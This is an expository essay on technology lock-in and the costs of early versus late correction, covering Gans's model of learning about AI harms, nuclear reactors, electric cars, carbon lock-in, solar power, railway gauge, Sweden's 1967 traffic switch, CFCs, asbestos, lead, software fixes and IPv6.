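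Gans's model has two periods. Invented numbers show how it works. Full adoption brings a benefit of 10 per period and, if the technology is harmful, damage of 30. Without any learning, a planner should adopt it only if the chance that it is harmful is below one in three. Now suppose that the chance is 40%, but that full adoption in the first period is certain to reveal any harm, and that the planner can then withdraw the technology. The first period has an expected loss of 2. With 60% probability the technology proves safe and yields 10 in the second period, for an expected gain of 6. The planner should adopt it despite expecting a loss at first, because the trial is worth more than it costs. In this example, adoption makes sense up to a 50% chance of harm. (Gans's January 2024 manuscript prints a higher limit because of a wrong sign in the formula, but learning still favours adoption once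 the sign is right.)

If nobody can withdraw the technology, a harmful trial commits the planner to a second period of damage. At a 40% chance of harm, the planner should not adopt it at all. At 35%, the planner should adopt it at a little under half of full scale, though a planner who couldn't learn from the trial would avoid it. At 30%, a planner who couldn't learn would adopt it fully, but one who can should start at about 58% of full scale and expand if no harm appears.

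Lab learning removes the reason to use the technology as an experiment. Suppose that at a 30% chance of harm, tests would detect a harmful technology half the time, and that adoption is irreversible. Full adoption now has an expected value of 2 over both periods, while waiting for the results and adopting only if they are clean has an expected value of 4. Gans's results for the first period, compared with a planner who cannot learn anything, are:

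| How people discover harm | Adoption is reversible | Adoption is irreversible |
|---|---|---|
| Through use | Faster | Slower for an optimist, and faster for some pessimists |
| Through tests, without use | No change | Slower for an optimist, and no change for a pessimist |

An optimist here is a planner who expects the technology to do more good than harm. Acemoglu and Lensman's advice applies to the bottom right cell of the table and Gans's case for faster adoption to the top left, so both can be correct about the situations they describe.

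Different harms from AI probably belong in different parts of the table. Gans notes that laboratory tests work well for products that behave in use much as they do in the laboratory, as many medicines do, but less well when people change their behaviour in response to the product. A test might show, for example, that generative AI makes students harder to assess and so reduces their motivation, but miss the personalised teaching that develops around it later. A new social media algorithm might look harmless in a short trial but still change behaviour once everybody uses it. This is a reason to set different rules for different uses. Acemoglu and Lensman also find that treating all sectors alike is generally not enough.

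The case for learning through use also depends on harm appearing quickly. In the example with a 40% chance of harm and reversible adoption, the planner expects to gain 4. If full adoption revealed a harmful technology only half the time, the expected gain would fall to zero, because seeing no harm in the first period would be much weaker evidence of safety. Years of apparently safe use prove little about harms like those of leaded petrol. Gans also concentrates on risks such as job losses, misinformation and cybersecurity threats rather than catastrophes. Learning through use is a very bad way to discover a risk if the first serious harm could be an irreversible disaster.

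Other policies affect how much this choice matters. Spending to limit damage, for example on better cybersecurity or support for people who lose their jobs, makes the technology less dangerous to try. But it also reduces the value of discovering harm early, so in Gans's model it partly substitutes for learning through use. In a later paper, Gans finds that rules applied after harm occurs, particularly legal liability, outperform advance restrictions in many situations. Such rules still require a government that can enforce them, and *Radical Optionality* argues for building that capacity before anyone knows which rules will be needed.

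Learning that a technology is harmful is of little use if no alternative is ready. Gans worries that market pressure and scientists' desire to beat established benchmarks concentrate AI research on a few designs. By the time a harm appears, the dominant design may be so far ahead that switching is impractical. Collingridge similarly worried that competition can lead rivals to perfect the same technology instead of exploring others. Gans therefore recommends public funding for designs that the market neglects, even while one design dominates use. The funding has to come early, but a government can provide it without knowing which design will prove safest.

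## Energy technology: what early action achieved and where it went wrong

In civil nuclear power, governments put much of their early money behind one design, the light-water reactor, which is the reverse of what Gans recommends. Light-water reactors use ordinary water to cool the core and to slow the neutrons that keep the chain reaction going, and they now make up more than four-fifths of the world's power reactors. In the 1950s, engineers were also working on reactors cooled by gas, heavy water and liquid metal.

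### How a submarine engine became the standard power station

In *Nuclear Power Reactors* (1990), the economist Robin Cowan traces the success of light-water reactors mainly to the US Navy. Hyman Rickover, who ran the Navy's reactor programme, needed a compact submarine engine quickly, and light water allowed a small core. The first nuclear submarine, the *Nautilus*, used light water and went to sea in 1955. The second used liquid sodium, which leaked, and the Navy replaced its reactor with a light-water one.

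The Cold War then led the American government to adapt the naval design for civil use. The government wanted a power station quickly, because Britain and the Soviet Union were building their own, and it gave the job to Rickover. His team adapted a reactor they had been designing for an aircraft carrier, and the station at Shippingport, Pennsylvania, began supplying electricity in December 1957. The government also offered European utilities loans and enriched uranium for light-water plants. The people making these decisions cared far more about speed and prestige than about cheap electricity.

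General Electric and Westinghouse widened the lead in the 1960s by selling utilities complete "turnkey" plants at a fixed price. The two companies lost heavily on 14 of these plants, according to the US Department of Energy's *Innovation Pathway Study* (2017). Utilities took the low prices as a sign of low costs and began ordering plants without the fixed price. They had ordered most of the plants that now exist before real figures were available on what the earliest commercial plants cost to build and run. Puffert notes that David had described this possibility in 1987, writing that a market may lock in before anyone knows the payoffs of the different paths.

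The two manufacturers sold at a loss to early customers in the hope of profits later, much as Liebowitz and Margolis expect the owner of a good technology to do. But they were selling the design they happened to have. Selling below cost protects a market from a bad choice only if the sellers know more than the buyers about which design is better, and nobody had built enough full-sized plants to know that.

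The evidence that another design would have been better is weaker than the evidence for how light water won. Cowan writes that light water is considered inferior to other technologies, and Arthur reported in 1989 that much of the engineering literature held that gas-cooled reactors would have been better if developed equally. Gas can leave the core much hotter than water can, so a gas-cooled plant turns more of its heat into electricity. However, Arthur's source was a 1981 article by Harold Agnew, then president of General Atomics, which sold gas-cooled reactors. The company's reactor at Fort St. Vrain in Colorado ran so unreliably that the plant's owner closed it in 1989.

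Britain tried gas-cooled reactors on a much larger scale. In May 1965 the government chose its own Advanced Gas-cooled Reactor over American light-water designs, and the minister of power told parliament that the country had hit the jackpot. The first station ordered, Dungeness B, supplied no electricity until 1983. The choice has a reputation as one of the worst decisions a British government ever made, according to Soft Machines' *Revisiting the UK's nuclear AGR programme*.

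Even the British case does not show that light water was the better technology, because the two technologies never received equal development. By 1965 light water had years of naval and commercial experience behind it, while competing British consortia built their gas-cooled stations to different designs. The Navy's early support probably decided which reactor became standard, but whether the world lost anything by it is an open question. The British case also shows the danger of trying to correct a suspected lock-in by backing a single national alternative.

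### Electric cars and a grid that came too late

Page and Arthur disagreed about the early car market, which has since been studied more closely. The economic historians Josef Taalbi and Hana Nielsen assembled data on more than 36,000 American passenger car models made between 1895 and 1942, and describe the results in Scientific American's *The New Deal Came Too Late for Electric Vehicles*. In 1900, only 20% of cars made in America ran on petrol, and the rest were electric or steam. Electric cars cost more, but not after adjusting for their performance. In the 1910s, electric cars averaged about 90 miles on a charge.

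Taalbi and Nielsen blame the electricity supply for the electric car's loss to petrol. Makers of electric cars could sell only where people could charge them, mostly in cities, and manufacturers chose their technology based on conditions around 1900. The grid spread later, but by the 1910s the industry had essentially committed to petrol. Private utilities saw little profit in households, and in the early 1930s most homes still had poor electricity or none.

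Taalbi and Nielsen then simulated a history in which the grid had spread at a similar pace but 15 or 20 years earlier. Electric cars would have won in the cities, while petrol cars would have been stronger for touring and in the countryside. *Infrastructure killed the electric car* (Bakker, 2021) reports that with a grid 20 years earlier, electric cars would have had 68 to 79% of the market and carbon dioxide emissions per car would have been 60% lower. Taalbi and Nielsen's article puts the carbon dioxide saving at up to 75% per mile travelled in 1940.

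The simulation is good evidence that infrastructure mattered, but no government could have made the change it models. Edison opened his first power station in New York in 1882, so spreading electricity 20 years earlier would have meant starting in 1862, before engineers had a practical generator. Bringing forward the federal loans that electrified the countryside would not have been enough either. Congress passed the Rural Electrification Act in 1936, and by 1916 the car industry had already settled on petrol. Cheap urban charging around 1900 might have worked, though its supporters would have had to argue for it on convenience and cost, since hardly anybody was worried about carbon dioxide.

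Norway provides evidence from an actual intervention. *Technology Adoption and Early Network Infrastructure Provision* (2022) studied electric car sales and charging stations in 422 Norwegian municipalities from 2010 to 2017, some of which began with no chargers. In its summary of the study, MIT CEEPR, an energy policy centre, reports that the first installations had a lasting and increasing effect on sales, while each new charger had less effect as the network grew. Spreading chargers over more stations also raised sales more than adding charging points at a few, because drivers worry about running out of power. Norway's planners had an advantage over anyone in 1900 because they already knew which kind of car they wanted people to buy.

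### Carbon lock-in and committed emissions

Petrol cars and coal-fired power stations belong to much larger systems. In *Understanding carbon lock-in*, Unruh (2000) argued that industrial economies as a whole have become locked in to fossil fuels. Technologies and institutions developed together, so that roads, service stations, engineering firms, ministries and subsidies all came to support the same fuels. Unruh calls such a combination a "techno-institutional complex", a term that describes a socio-technical system but emphasises the role of government. Seto and colleagues (2016) add people's behaviour as another source of inertia.

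Unruh mainly wanted to explain why energy-saving measures that appear to pay for themselves spread so slowly. A British government study in 1980 found cost-effective ways to reduce the energy used per unit of national output by 20%. Ten years later, after the country had made those savings, a study found cost-effective ways to save another 20%. Many economists reply that such measures must have costs the engineers overlooked. This is the same disagreement as the one over keyboards, on a far larger scale, and Unruh concedes that systematic research had not settled it.

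Unruh regards carbon lock-in as persistent but not permanent. In a follow-up paper, Unruh (2002) suggests that escaping it may require forces from outside the system. In other cases, these have included treaties, such as the one that phased out ozone-depleting chemicals.

Researchers measure one part of carbon lock-in as "committed emissions", the carbon dioxide that existing equipment will release if its owners keep running it as they have until it wears out. *Committed emissions from existing energy infrastructure jeopardize 1.5C target* (Tong et al., 2019) put the figure at 658 billion tonnes, more than half of it from electricity generation. China accounted for 41% of the total, the United States for 9% and the European Union for 7%. Power plants then proposed or under construction would add 188 billion tonnes. The 2022 mitigation report from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change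 (IPCC) gave almost the same central figures, 660 billion tonnes for existing infrastructure and 850 billion including planned projects.

The IPCC's *Summary for Policymakers* estimates that every 1,000 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide warms the planet by about 0.45°C, so running the existing equipment to the end of its life would add roughly 0.3°C. For an even chance of keeping warming to 1.5°C, the world could emit 500 billion tonnes from the start of 2020, less than this equipment alone would release. By late 2025 only 170 billion tonnes were left, about four years of emissions at current rates, according to Future Earth's *Global Carbon Budget* (2025). The International Energy Agency (IEA) calculated that equipment in use or under construction would lead to 1.65°C of warming if run as in the past (reported by Axios, 2020).

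*Existing fossil fuel extraction would warm the world beyond 1.5 °C* instead counts the 936 billion tonnes committed by oil fields, gas fields and coal mines that companies have already developed or begun to build. Adding the two totals together would double-count some emissions, because power stations burn the coal that the mines produce.

Tong and colleagues' estimate ranges from 226 to 1,479 billion tonnes, depending on how long equipment lasts and how heavily people use it, both of which can still be changed. In 2025 companies added 97 gigawatts of coal-fired capacity, the most in ten years, and nearly 70% of the coal units due to retire that year did not, according to Carbon Brief's *New coal plants hit 10-year global high in 2025*. Yet while coal capacity rose by 3.5%, coal generation fell by 0.6%, according to IET's *Worldwide growth in coal plants continued in 2025 despite lower generation*,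 because new wind and solar met almost all the growth in electricity demand in China and India.

If the 97 gigawatts released 0.9 tonnes per megawatt-hour, they would emit roughly 15 billion tonnes running half the time for 40 years, but only about 5 billion running a quarter of the time for 25 years. Building a plant commits its owners to the cost and makes the emissions likely but not certain. A late correction can therefore still prevent most of the damage, though it leaves expensive equipment idle.

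### The dispute over when to cut emissions

In the 1990s economists and climate scientists argued about when to cut emissions. Wigley, Richels and Edmonds (1996), in *Economic and environmental choices in the stabilization of atmospheric CO2 concentrations*, pointed out that many emission paths lead to the same concentration of carbon dioxide. They favoured paths that stay close to business as usual at first and fall more steeply later. Power stations and factories last for decades, so starting later lets owners replace them when they wear out. Money not spent now can earn a return in the meantime, and better technology should make later cuts cheaper. Carbon dioxide emitted early also has longer to leave the atmosphere, so a later path can allow somewhat higher total emissions. They did not recommend doing nothing, because cheap technology later would depend on research now.

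Ha-Duong, Grubb and Hourcade (1997) replied in *Influence of socioeconomic inertia and uncertainty on optimal CO2-emission abatement* that the models in use understated how hard it is to change the energy system. If rapid change costs disproportionately more than gradual change, spreading the effort over a longer period is cheaper. And since nobody knew how low the limit on atmospheric carbon dioxide would eventually have to be, a country that waited might have to make an extremely fast and expensive transition. They concluded that if there was a significant chance of having to keep carbon dioxide below about double its pre-industrial level, cuts should start immediately, beginning with new and replacement investments.

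Careful people could disagree about whether to cut emissions early or late, because the cheaper choice can depend on the interest rate used to discount later costs. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a country has to reduce its emissions by 60 points within six decades, and that the cost in each decade is the square of the points cut in it. Cutting 10 points every decade costs 600 in total, while waiting three decades and then cutting 20 points a decade costs 1,200. At an interest rate of 3% a year, the steady path costs 324 in present value and the late path 379. At 5%, the steady path costs 245 and the late path 184. The example understates the cost of delay, because the late path also emits more along the way and would require deeper cuts at the end to meet the same concentration target.

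The two sides also disagreed about how technology improves. If it improves simply with time, waiting makes better technology available for free, but if it improves because people build and use low-carbon equipment, cuts made after waiting will be nearly as expensive as early ones. Much of this argument about cost therefore depends on whether improvement requires use, which parallels Gans's distinction between discovering harm through tests and discovering it through use.

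The warning about an uncertain ceiling proved right. Much of the 1990s discussion centred on a ceiling of 550 parts per million, roughly double the pre-industrial level, but the temperature goals that governments adopted in Paris in 2015 require one well below that. Meanwhile, fossil fuel emissions kept rising, reaching a record 38.1 billion tonnes in 2025. In *Global carbon emissions and decarbonization in 2025*, Deng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) expect the carbon budget for an even chance of limiting warming to 1.5°C to run out by 2029. Waiting gave governments more time to learn about the climate but left them too little time to meet a strict target gradually.

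### Steering research

*The Environment and Directed Technical Change* (Acemoglu, Aghion, Bursztyn and colleagues, 2012) models new technology as the result of researchers choosing to improve either a "clean" or a "dirty" technology. Each improvement builds on earlier ones of the same kind. When the two technologies are good substitutes, the more advanced one has the larger market and is more profitable for researchers to improve. So if the dirty technology starts ahead, researchers keep improving it and its lead grows, as A's did in Arthur's market.

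Suppose the dirty technology is twice as productive as the clean one, and whichever one researchers work on improves by 2% a year while the other stands still. If a government redirects all research immediately, the clean technology catches up in 35 years. If it waits ten years, the dirty technology will be 2.4 times as productive and catching up will take another 45 years, so a ten-year delay postpones the crossover by twenty years. The economy grows more slowly while the clean technology is catching up, because researchers are working on the less productive technology. The paper identifies the longer period of slow growth as the cost of delay.

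After the crossover the government can stop intervening, since researchers now earn more from the clean technology. A temporary policy can therefore have a permanent effect, but only if it lasts long enough. If the government in the example stopped after 30 years, the dirty technology would still be about 10% ahead and researchers would go back to it. The best policy in the model combines research subsidies with a carbon tax, because without the subsidies the tax would have to be higher.

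These results depend on how well the clean technology can replace the dirty one. If it can do so only partly, the policy may have to be permanent. The model also assumes that neither technology benefits from advances in the other or in the rest of the economy, which probably exaggerates the harm from waiting. Electric cars, for example, benefited greatly from lithium-ion batteries, which manufacturers first developed for camcorders, phones and laptops.

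Aghion, Dechezleprêtre, Hemous and colleagues (2016) tested the mechanism using car patents from 80 countries in *Carbon Taxes, Path Dependency, and Directed Technical Change*. They classified patents for combustion engines as dirty and patents for electric, hybrid or hydrogen cars as clean. Carmakers face different fuel prices because they sell in different countries. Firms that faced higher fuel prices, including taxes, filed more clean patents and fewer dirty ones. A 10% higher price was associated with roughly 10% more clean patents.

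Firms that had filed more clean patents in the past also tended to file more later, as did firms whose inventors worked in places where others were filing them. This is path dependence in Pierson's narrow sense. It supports early action, but the response to fuel prices shows that firms that did a lot of combustion-engine research could still change direction when conditions changed. Patents measure what firms invent, so these findings don't establish which cars people ended up driving.

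### Solar power

Solar power is the best example of successful early policy. In the mid-1970s, solar panels cost about $100 per watt of capacity in 2019 dollars. In 2025, Chinese manufacturers were selling them for around 10 cents a watt. The world installed 553 gigawatts of solar panels in 2024 (Canary Media, 2025), and solar and wind together supplied more than 17% of global electricity in 2025 (Mongabay, *Record fossil fuel emissions in 2025 despite renewables buildout, report says*, 2025). *Solar surge will send coal power tumbling by 2030, IEA data reveals* (Evans and Viisainen, 2024) reports a projection that solar will be the largest source of electricity by 2033.

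Governments bought or subsidised solar panels long before solar power could compete with coal. The United States paid for early research and bought panels in the 1970s and 1980s, and Japan began subsidising rooftop systems in 1994. Germany's law of 2000 guaranteed owners about 51 euro cents per kilowatt-hour for 20 years, several times the wholesale price of electricity. The guarantee created a market large enough for manufacturers, increasingly Chinese ones, to build big factories.

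The learning rate, the usual summary of what followed, is the percentage by which the price falls each time cumulative production doubles. Most estimates for solar panels lie between 20 and 25%. At 20%, ten doublings, or about a thousandfold growth in cumulative production, cut the price by nearly 90%.

At a learning rate of 20% per doubling, early purchases lower the price much more than later ones. When the world has installed 1 gigawatt, one more doubles the total and lowers the price by 20%. When it has installed 1,000, one more lowers the price by about 0.03%. But the direct effect of the early gigawatt fades. If nobody's later purchases changed, the world would eventually have 1,001 gigawatts instead of 1,000, and the price would be only about 0.03% lower. The effect lasts only if the lower price brings in buyers who would otherwise have stayed away, and their purchases lower the price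 again.

The learning rate alone cannot prove that production experience lowered prices. Suppose production grows by 30% a year and the price falls by 8% a year for unrelated reasons, such as advances in the chip industry. Each time total production doubles, about every 2.6 years, the price falls by 20%. An analyst would find a learning rate of 20% even though experience contributed nothing. The economist William Nordhaus made this criticism of learning models in 2014. Falling prices also increase sales, so cause and effect run both ways.

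Kavlak, McNerney and Trancik (2018), in *Evaluating the causes of cost reduction in photovoltaic modules*, avoided part of the problem by starting from engineering factors such as silicon use, efficiency and factory size. They calculated how much each factor contributed to a fall of about 97% in the cost of panels between 1980 and 2012, then examined what had caused each change. They attributed about 60% of the fall to policies that enlarged the market, mainly because larger markets led firms to do more research and build bigger factories. That figure covers every country's policies over three decades, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the first subsidies. It also doesn't show how soon other buyers would have appeared without those policies. Early policy very likely brought cheap solar power forward by an unknown number of years.

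Solar panels were also easier to add to an existing system than electric cars were. An inverter turns their output into the same alternating current that a coal plant supplies, so a household can switch without waiting for its neighbours or buying new appliances. The main obstacle was price, which subsidies can reduce, whereas early electric cars also needed places to charge.

The success has had limits. German customers paid much of the early cost of solar power, but China now makes more than half of the world's panels, and several of Germany's leading manufacturers went bankrupt. Cheap clean power has not yet reduced total emissions. Deng and colleagues estimate that emissions from power generation fell 0.9% in 2025, while total emissions from fossil fuels and industry rose 0.7%.

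Other early bets on energy failed. In 1980 the United States created the Synthetic Fuels Corporation to replace imported oil with fuel made from coal and shale, with a target of 500,000 barrels a day by 1987. Oil prices collapsed, and Congress closed the corporation in 1986, when production was still far below the target. In 2009 the US government guaranteed a $535 million loan to Solyndra, whose tube-shaped solar panels avoided silicon at a time when silicon was expensive. Silicon became cheap, and the company went bankrupt in 2011. The officials who approved the loan correctly expected solar power to have a future but chose the wrong kind of panel.

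Wind power offers a closer comparison, because two governments supported the same technology at about the same time. West Germany paid for Growian, a 3-megawatt turbine far larger than any its builders had experience with. It ran for only about 420 hours between 1983 and 1987 before its owners dismantled it. Denmark began subsidising buyers of turbines in 1979, when a typical turbine had a capacity of a few dozen kilowatts, and let them choose among manufacturers. Many of these turbines broke down too, but the manufacturers could fix the faults in the next model, and they built larger turbines as they learned.

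## Late corrections that worked, and what they cost

The cost of a late correction depends heavily on how many people have to act together and how much of their existing equipment they can keep. Danish turbine makers could fix a fault in the next machine they built because each turbine worked by itself. A railway has much less freedom to change its gauge, the distance between the rails, because every new locomotive has to run on the old track. Even so, railways across a whole region have changed gauge, in one case in two days.

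### Railway gauge

The English engineer George Stephenson gained his early experience on a tramway that served a few mines near Newcastle and had rails 4 feet 8½ inches apart. He kept that gauge for the Liverpool and Manchester Railway, which opened in 1830 and became a model for early railways in Britain, continental Europe and North America. Puffert points out that the rival team for the contract had proposed 5 feet 6 inches, and that Stephenson would have been used to a different gauge if he had worked on almost any other mining tramway.

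From the late 1830s, locomotive builders wanted more room between the wheels for powerful engines, so railways in several new regions chose gauges broader than Stephenson's. Better locomotive design soon removed most of that advantage. By the 1860s some engineers preferred narrow gauges, which allow sharper curves and so need fewer bridges and tunnels in rugged country. Within each region, later lines nearly always copied the gauge of the lines they joined. Puffert's *Standardization of Track Gauge on North American Railways* (2000) counts nine gauge regions in the eastern half of the continent by the mid-1860s. As other gauges spread, the share of track with Stephenson's gauge fell from 80% to 55%. Six gauges were in wide use in North America by the 1870s.

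This variety of gauges did little harm while railways carried mostly local traffic. Once goods travelled further, workers had to move them to another train or lift the wagons onto different wheels wherever the gauge changed. Railways gradually converted, and by the 1880s the South was the only large part of the United States that had not adopted the standard gauge. About three-quarters of its track had rails 5 feet apart.

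The southern railways converted 13,000 miles of track to a narrower gauge on 31 May and 1 June 1886. They already belonged to a cartel, which made it easier to agree on a date and a method. In the preceding weeks, workers drove a new row of spikes three inches inside one rail, so that during the conversion they only had to pull out the old spikes and slide the rail across. The new gauge was half an inch wider than the standard, close enough for the same trains to use both. Because the new gauge was narrower than the old one, the existing sleepers, bridges and tunnels were wide enough. Freight then moved from steamships to the railways, but rates did not fall, probably because the cartel still set them, and its members kept much of the benefit.

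Britain's Great Western Railway used a gauge of just over 7 feet for more than half a century. It added a third rail to much of its track so that trains of either gauge could run, and it converted the last broad-gauge lines over a weekend in May 1892.

Spain has kept its own rail gauge, about nine inches wider than the standard. Conversion would mainly help traffic across the French border, but it would require changes throughout the network, at an estimated cost of $5 billion. According to Puffert, different gauges have survived where a region's network had grown large and expensive to convert before the value of converting became clear. Spain has partly solved the problem by building most of its high-speed lines to the standard gauge since 1992 and by using some trains that can adjust their wheels to run on both gauges.

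None of the rails or wheels from the early nineteenth century is still in use, but their gauge is, because each replacement had to fit the equipment around it. The conversions corrected the incompatibility between gauges, which was expensive at every boundary, but kept Stephenson's gauge, which is only slightly worse than it might have been. Puffert writes that many railway engineers today would prefer a broader gauge if they could start again, but don't think the gain would justify the cost of changing.

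### Sweden changes sides

Until 1967 Swedes drove on the left, while people in neighbouring Norway, Finland and Denmark drove on the right. Almost all Swedish cars nevertheless had the steering wheel on the left, as in those countries, because of international trade and buyers' preferences. This put the driver next to the kerb, with a poor view of oncoming traffic when overtaking.

Parliament had first considered switching sides about forty years earlier. In a 1955 referendum, 83% of voters chose to stay on the left. In May 1963, Parliament voted by almost six to one to switch anyway, which left more than four years to prepare.

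*Sweden Changes to Right-Hand Driving*, by the American highway official Baldwin, describes the work. Road crews replaced or added about 220,000 signs and kept many of them covered until the day of the change. They painted the new road markings white while drivers still followed the old yellow ones. Bus companies had to rebuild or replace buses whose doors opened on the wrong side. The planners considered training drivers in advance, but concentrated the training around the change itself because simulator tests showed that people who practised driving on the right and then went back to the left made more mistakes.

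At 5 a.m. on Sunday 3 September 1967, drivers all over Sweden switched to the right side of the road. The authorities stopped ordinary traffic for only five hours in most places, and for 28 in Stockholm. Nearly 150,000 volunteers helped pedestrians at busy crossings. Two months later, a poll found 57% of people in favour of the change and 20% against.

Sweden's 1967 switch to driving on the right cost more than 600 million kronor, then about $120 million, or 5% of what the country spent on motor transport in a year. Slightly more than half paid for converting vehicles, mainly buses, and about 40% for roads and signals. Estimates had put the cost at 16 million kronor in 1943, 27 million in 1946 and 215 million in 1959. The final cost was about 37 times the 1943 estimate, and general inflation accounts for only a small part of the increase. Sweden had far more vehicles and roads to convert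 by 1967. But the comparison exaggerates the cost of waiting, because the final cost includes some work that cities would have done anyway. In Stockholm, 15 to 20% of the cost was for projects that the city had postponed until the switch.

Popular Science reports that drivers had 157 reported accidents on the first day, far fewer than usual. Official figures in Trafikanalys' *Vägtrafikskador 2014* (2015) show that road deaths fell from 1,313 in 1966 to 1,077 in 1967, then rose to 1,262 in 1968 and 1,307 in 1970. The insurers' association Svensk Försäkring describes the drop as temporary in *Antal dödade och skadade i trafiken* (2021). People may have driven more carefully for a while, and the government had also lowered speed limits.

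These totals do not account for the growth in traffic. In *The causal effect of wrong-hand drive vehicles on road safety*, Roesel (2017) compared Sweden with a combination of European countries whose accident figures matched Sweden's after 1967, when they all drove on the right in cars with the steering wheel on the left. Before 1967, when Swedes still drove on the left, Sweden's figures were worse than the combination's. Roesel estimates that the switch reduced the risk of accidents, injuries and deaths by about 30%, and that switching earlier would have saved more than 4,000 lives between 1953 and 1966. Sweden recorded 8,393 road deaths from 1960 to 1966, and 30% of those is about 2,500.

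The estimate assumes that nothing else made Sweden safer relative to the other countries at about the same time. Roesel told Popular Science that the switch, not lower speeds or other safety measures, probably explains the improvement. Even if the true effect was only half as large, the delay led to some 2,000 deaths, a much greater loss than the increase in the bill. Baldwin lists growing cross-border traffic and accidents involving foreign cars in Sweden among the reasons for the switch, but not the poor view from the kerb side. Sweden may therefore have waited so long partly because few people knew how much safer the switch would make its roads.

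### Ozone, asbestos and lead

Some substances continue to do harm for decades after people stop using them, so a late correction leaves damage that nobody can prevent. In 2001, the first volume of the European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* described asbestos and chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which manufacturers used in refrigerators and spray cans, as hazards with "pipelines" of unstoppable consequences.

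In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland published the first warning that CFCs could damage the ozone layer. The United States banned most CFC spray cans in 1978. British scientists reported the ozone hole over Antarctica in 1985, and governments agreed on the Montreal Protocol in 1987. According to slides from the environmental health network CHE (2013), which cite the United Nations Environment Programme, action from 1987 avoided 20 million skin cancers and 130 million cases of cataract. But CFCs stay in the atmosphere for decades, and in 2023 a UN-backed scientific panel did not expect the Antarctic ozone layer to recover to its 1980 level until around 2066.

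A small number of chemical companies made most of the world's CFCs, and they could expect to sell the replacements. Owners could usually keep their old refrigerators until the machines wore out. The Montreal Protocol restricted trade with countries that didn't join, and richer countries later paid for changes in poorer ones. The correction created a new problem because some of the replacements are powerful greenhouse gases, and governments agreed in 2016 to reduce those too.

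Asbestos took far longer to correct. In 1898, British factory inspectors reported that its dust was harming workers, but a ban throughout the European Union took effect only in 2005. The early reports concerned lung damage, and researchers established the link with mesothelioma, a cancer of the lining of the lungs and other organs, only around 1960. Even counting from 1965, when the agency considers the risk to have become known, European governments took forty years to complete the ban. In *The Precautionary Principle*, the campaigner Laurie Kazan-Allen estimates that asbestos disease will have killed 500,000 people in six western European countries by 2029.

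Asbestos was hard to replace because it had thousands of uses, from brake linings to roofing, and each needed its own substitute. Mesothelioma also usually appears decades after exposure, so a factory could seem safe for most of a worker's career. A ban on new asbestos leaves the old material in buildings. Britain's Health and Safety Executive still attributes about 5,000 deaths a year to past exposure.

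The second volume of the European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2013) covers leaded petrol. American refiners began adding lead to petrol in the 1920s to stop engines from knocking, and public health scientists warned against it in 1925. The United States began removing the lead in the 1970s, and in 2021 Algeria became the last country to stop selling leaded petrol for cars. The United Nations Environment Programme estimates that ending its use prevents more than 1.2 million early deaths a year. In American national health surveys, average blood lead levels fell by 78% between the late 1970s and about 1990, mainly because of the removal of lead from petrol, though food companies also stopped using lead solder in cans.

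The switch to unleaded petrol became easier when American carmakers began fitting catalytic converters to 1975 models to reduce other pollution. Lead ruins these converters, so filling stations had to supply unleaded petrol, but they could still sell leaded petrol to drivers of older cars. Alcohol could have prevented knocking in the 1920s, and only a few companies made the lead additive, but no early correction followed because the industry profited from lead and paid for much of the research into its safety, including Kehoe's.

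The agency's collection is useful evidence of how long governments can take to respond to a warning, but not of how often they should act on one. Its contributors chose cases in which the hazard proved real, and many had taken part in the events. Joe Farman, for example, who wrote the chapter on CFCs, helped discover the ozone hole. To judge the cost of acting on every warning, we would also need a list of those that turned out to be wrong.

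### The price of late software fixes

Software engineers often say that a mistake in a program's requirements, the statement of what it should do, costs up to a hundred times more to fix late in a project than at the start. *Are Delayed Issues Harder to Resolve* (Menzies, Nichols and colleagues, 2016) traces this rule mainly to a 1976 paper and a 1981 textbook by the American engineer Barry Boehm.

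One of Boehm's charts shows the cost of fixing a requirements mistake rising about 40-fold by the time customers test the program. Another shows it rising a hundredfold before delivery for large projects, and much less for small ones. The figures came from large systems built in the 1970s at companies such as IBM and Bell Labs, and the individual measurements are not available. Many later writers repeated the claim that late fixes cost far more, but added no evidence. A 2004 report on NASA projects listed nine sources for it, but Menzies and colleagues found that only one, Boehm's book, was based on real project data.

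Other evidence is mixed. Engineers from IBM and Toshiba told a workshop that, in large projects, mistakes found after delivery cost 117 and 137 times as much to fix as those found early. But at NASA's Johnson Space Center, some less critical faults took an average of 1.2 hours to fix early in a project and 1.5 hours to fix late.

Menzies and colleagues looked for the effect in 171 projects from 2006 to 2014. The developers recorded when they had made each mistake, when they removed it and how long they worked on reviews and tests. The median times per mistake, in minutes, were:

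| When developers made the mistake | Fixed in the first review | Fixed in testing of single parts | Fixed in testing of combined parts | Fixed in testing of the whole system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requirements | 13 | 10 | 33 | 24 |
| Design | 11 | 11 | 17 | 13 |
| Writing code | 10 | 12 | 14 | 13 |

The slowest tenth of fixes did not take enormously longer in later stages either. For requirements mistakes, these fixes took at least 42 minutes when the mistake was found in the first review and at least 126 minutes when it was found in testing of the whole system. Only one late stage stood out in the statistical tests. Planning mistakes took 24 minutes to fix when developers found them while testing single parts, compared with 8 minutes in the first review.

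These results rule out a hundredfold rise in fix times for projects like the ones studied, but they do not show that delay has no effect. Fix times varied so much that even a rise from 13 to 33 minutes did not count as a clear difference. The projects were also mostly small, with a median team of six or seven people and a median length of about two months. All used the same management method, which emphasises early reviews. Two of the authors worked for the organisation that had developed and promoted it.

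The study's biggest gap is that its data stop before delivery. A developer who finds a mistake during testing can change the program and test it again. Once customers have built their own systems around the mistake, even a ten-minute fix may break those systems. Menzies and colleagues suggest that better tools and methods have made late changes easier since Boehm's day, when programmers worked with punched cards. They also accept that the old rule, that mistakes get harder to fix the later they are found, may still hold for very large systems and for basic design decisions that many other parts depend on.

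### A replacement for internet addresses

The internet's basic addressing system, IPv4, came into general use in 1983 and allows about 4.3 billion addresses, fewer than one for each person alive today. Engineers saw the shortage coming and published the first specification of a replacement, IPv6, in 1995. IPv6 has far more addresses than anyone expects to need, but a device that uses only IPv6 can't communicate directly with one that uses only IPv4.

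Network operators have to run both IPv4 and IPv6 or translate between them. An operator that adopts IPv6 early pays for the new system but still needs IPv4 to reach anyone who hasn't switched. Operators also found a way to let many devices share one IPv4 address, which made the address shortage less urgent. The central registry handed out its last large blocks of IPv4 addresses in 2011. When major websites switched on IPv6 permanently in June 2012, only about 1% of Google's users connected over IPv6. Google now measures that share at about half, three decades after IPv6 was first specified.

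In France and India, well over two-thirds of Google's users connect through IPv6, while in Spain only a small minority do. India's share grew quickly after the mobile operator Jio, which had no old network to convert, opened a national network in 2016 that used IPv6 from the start.

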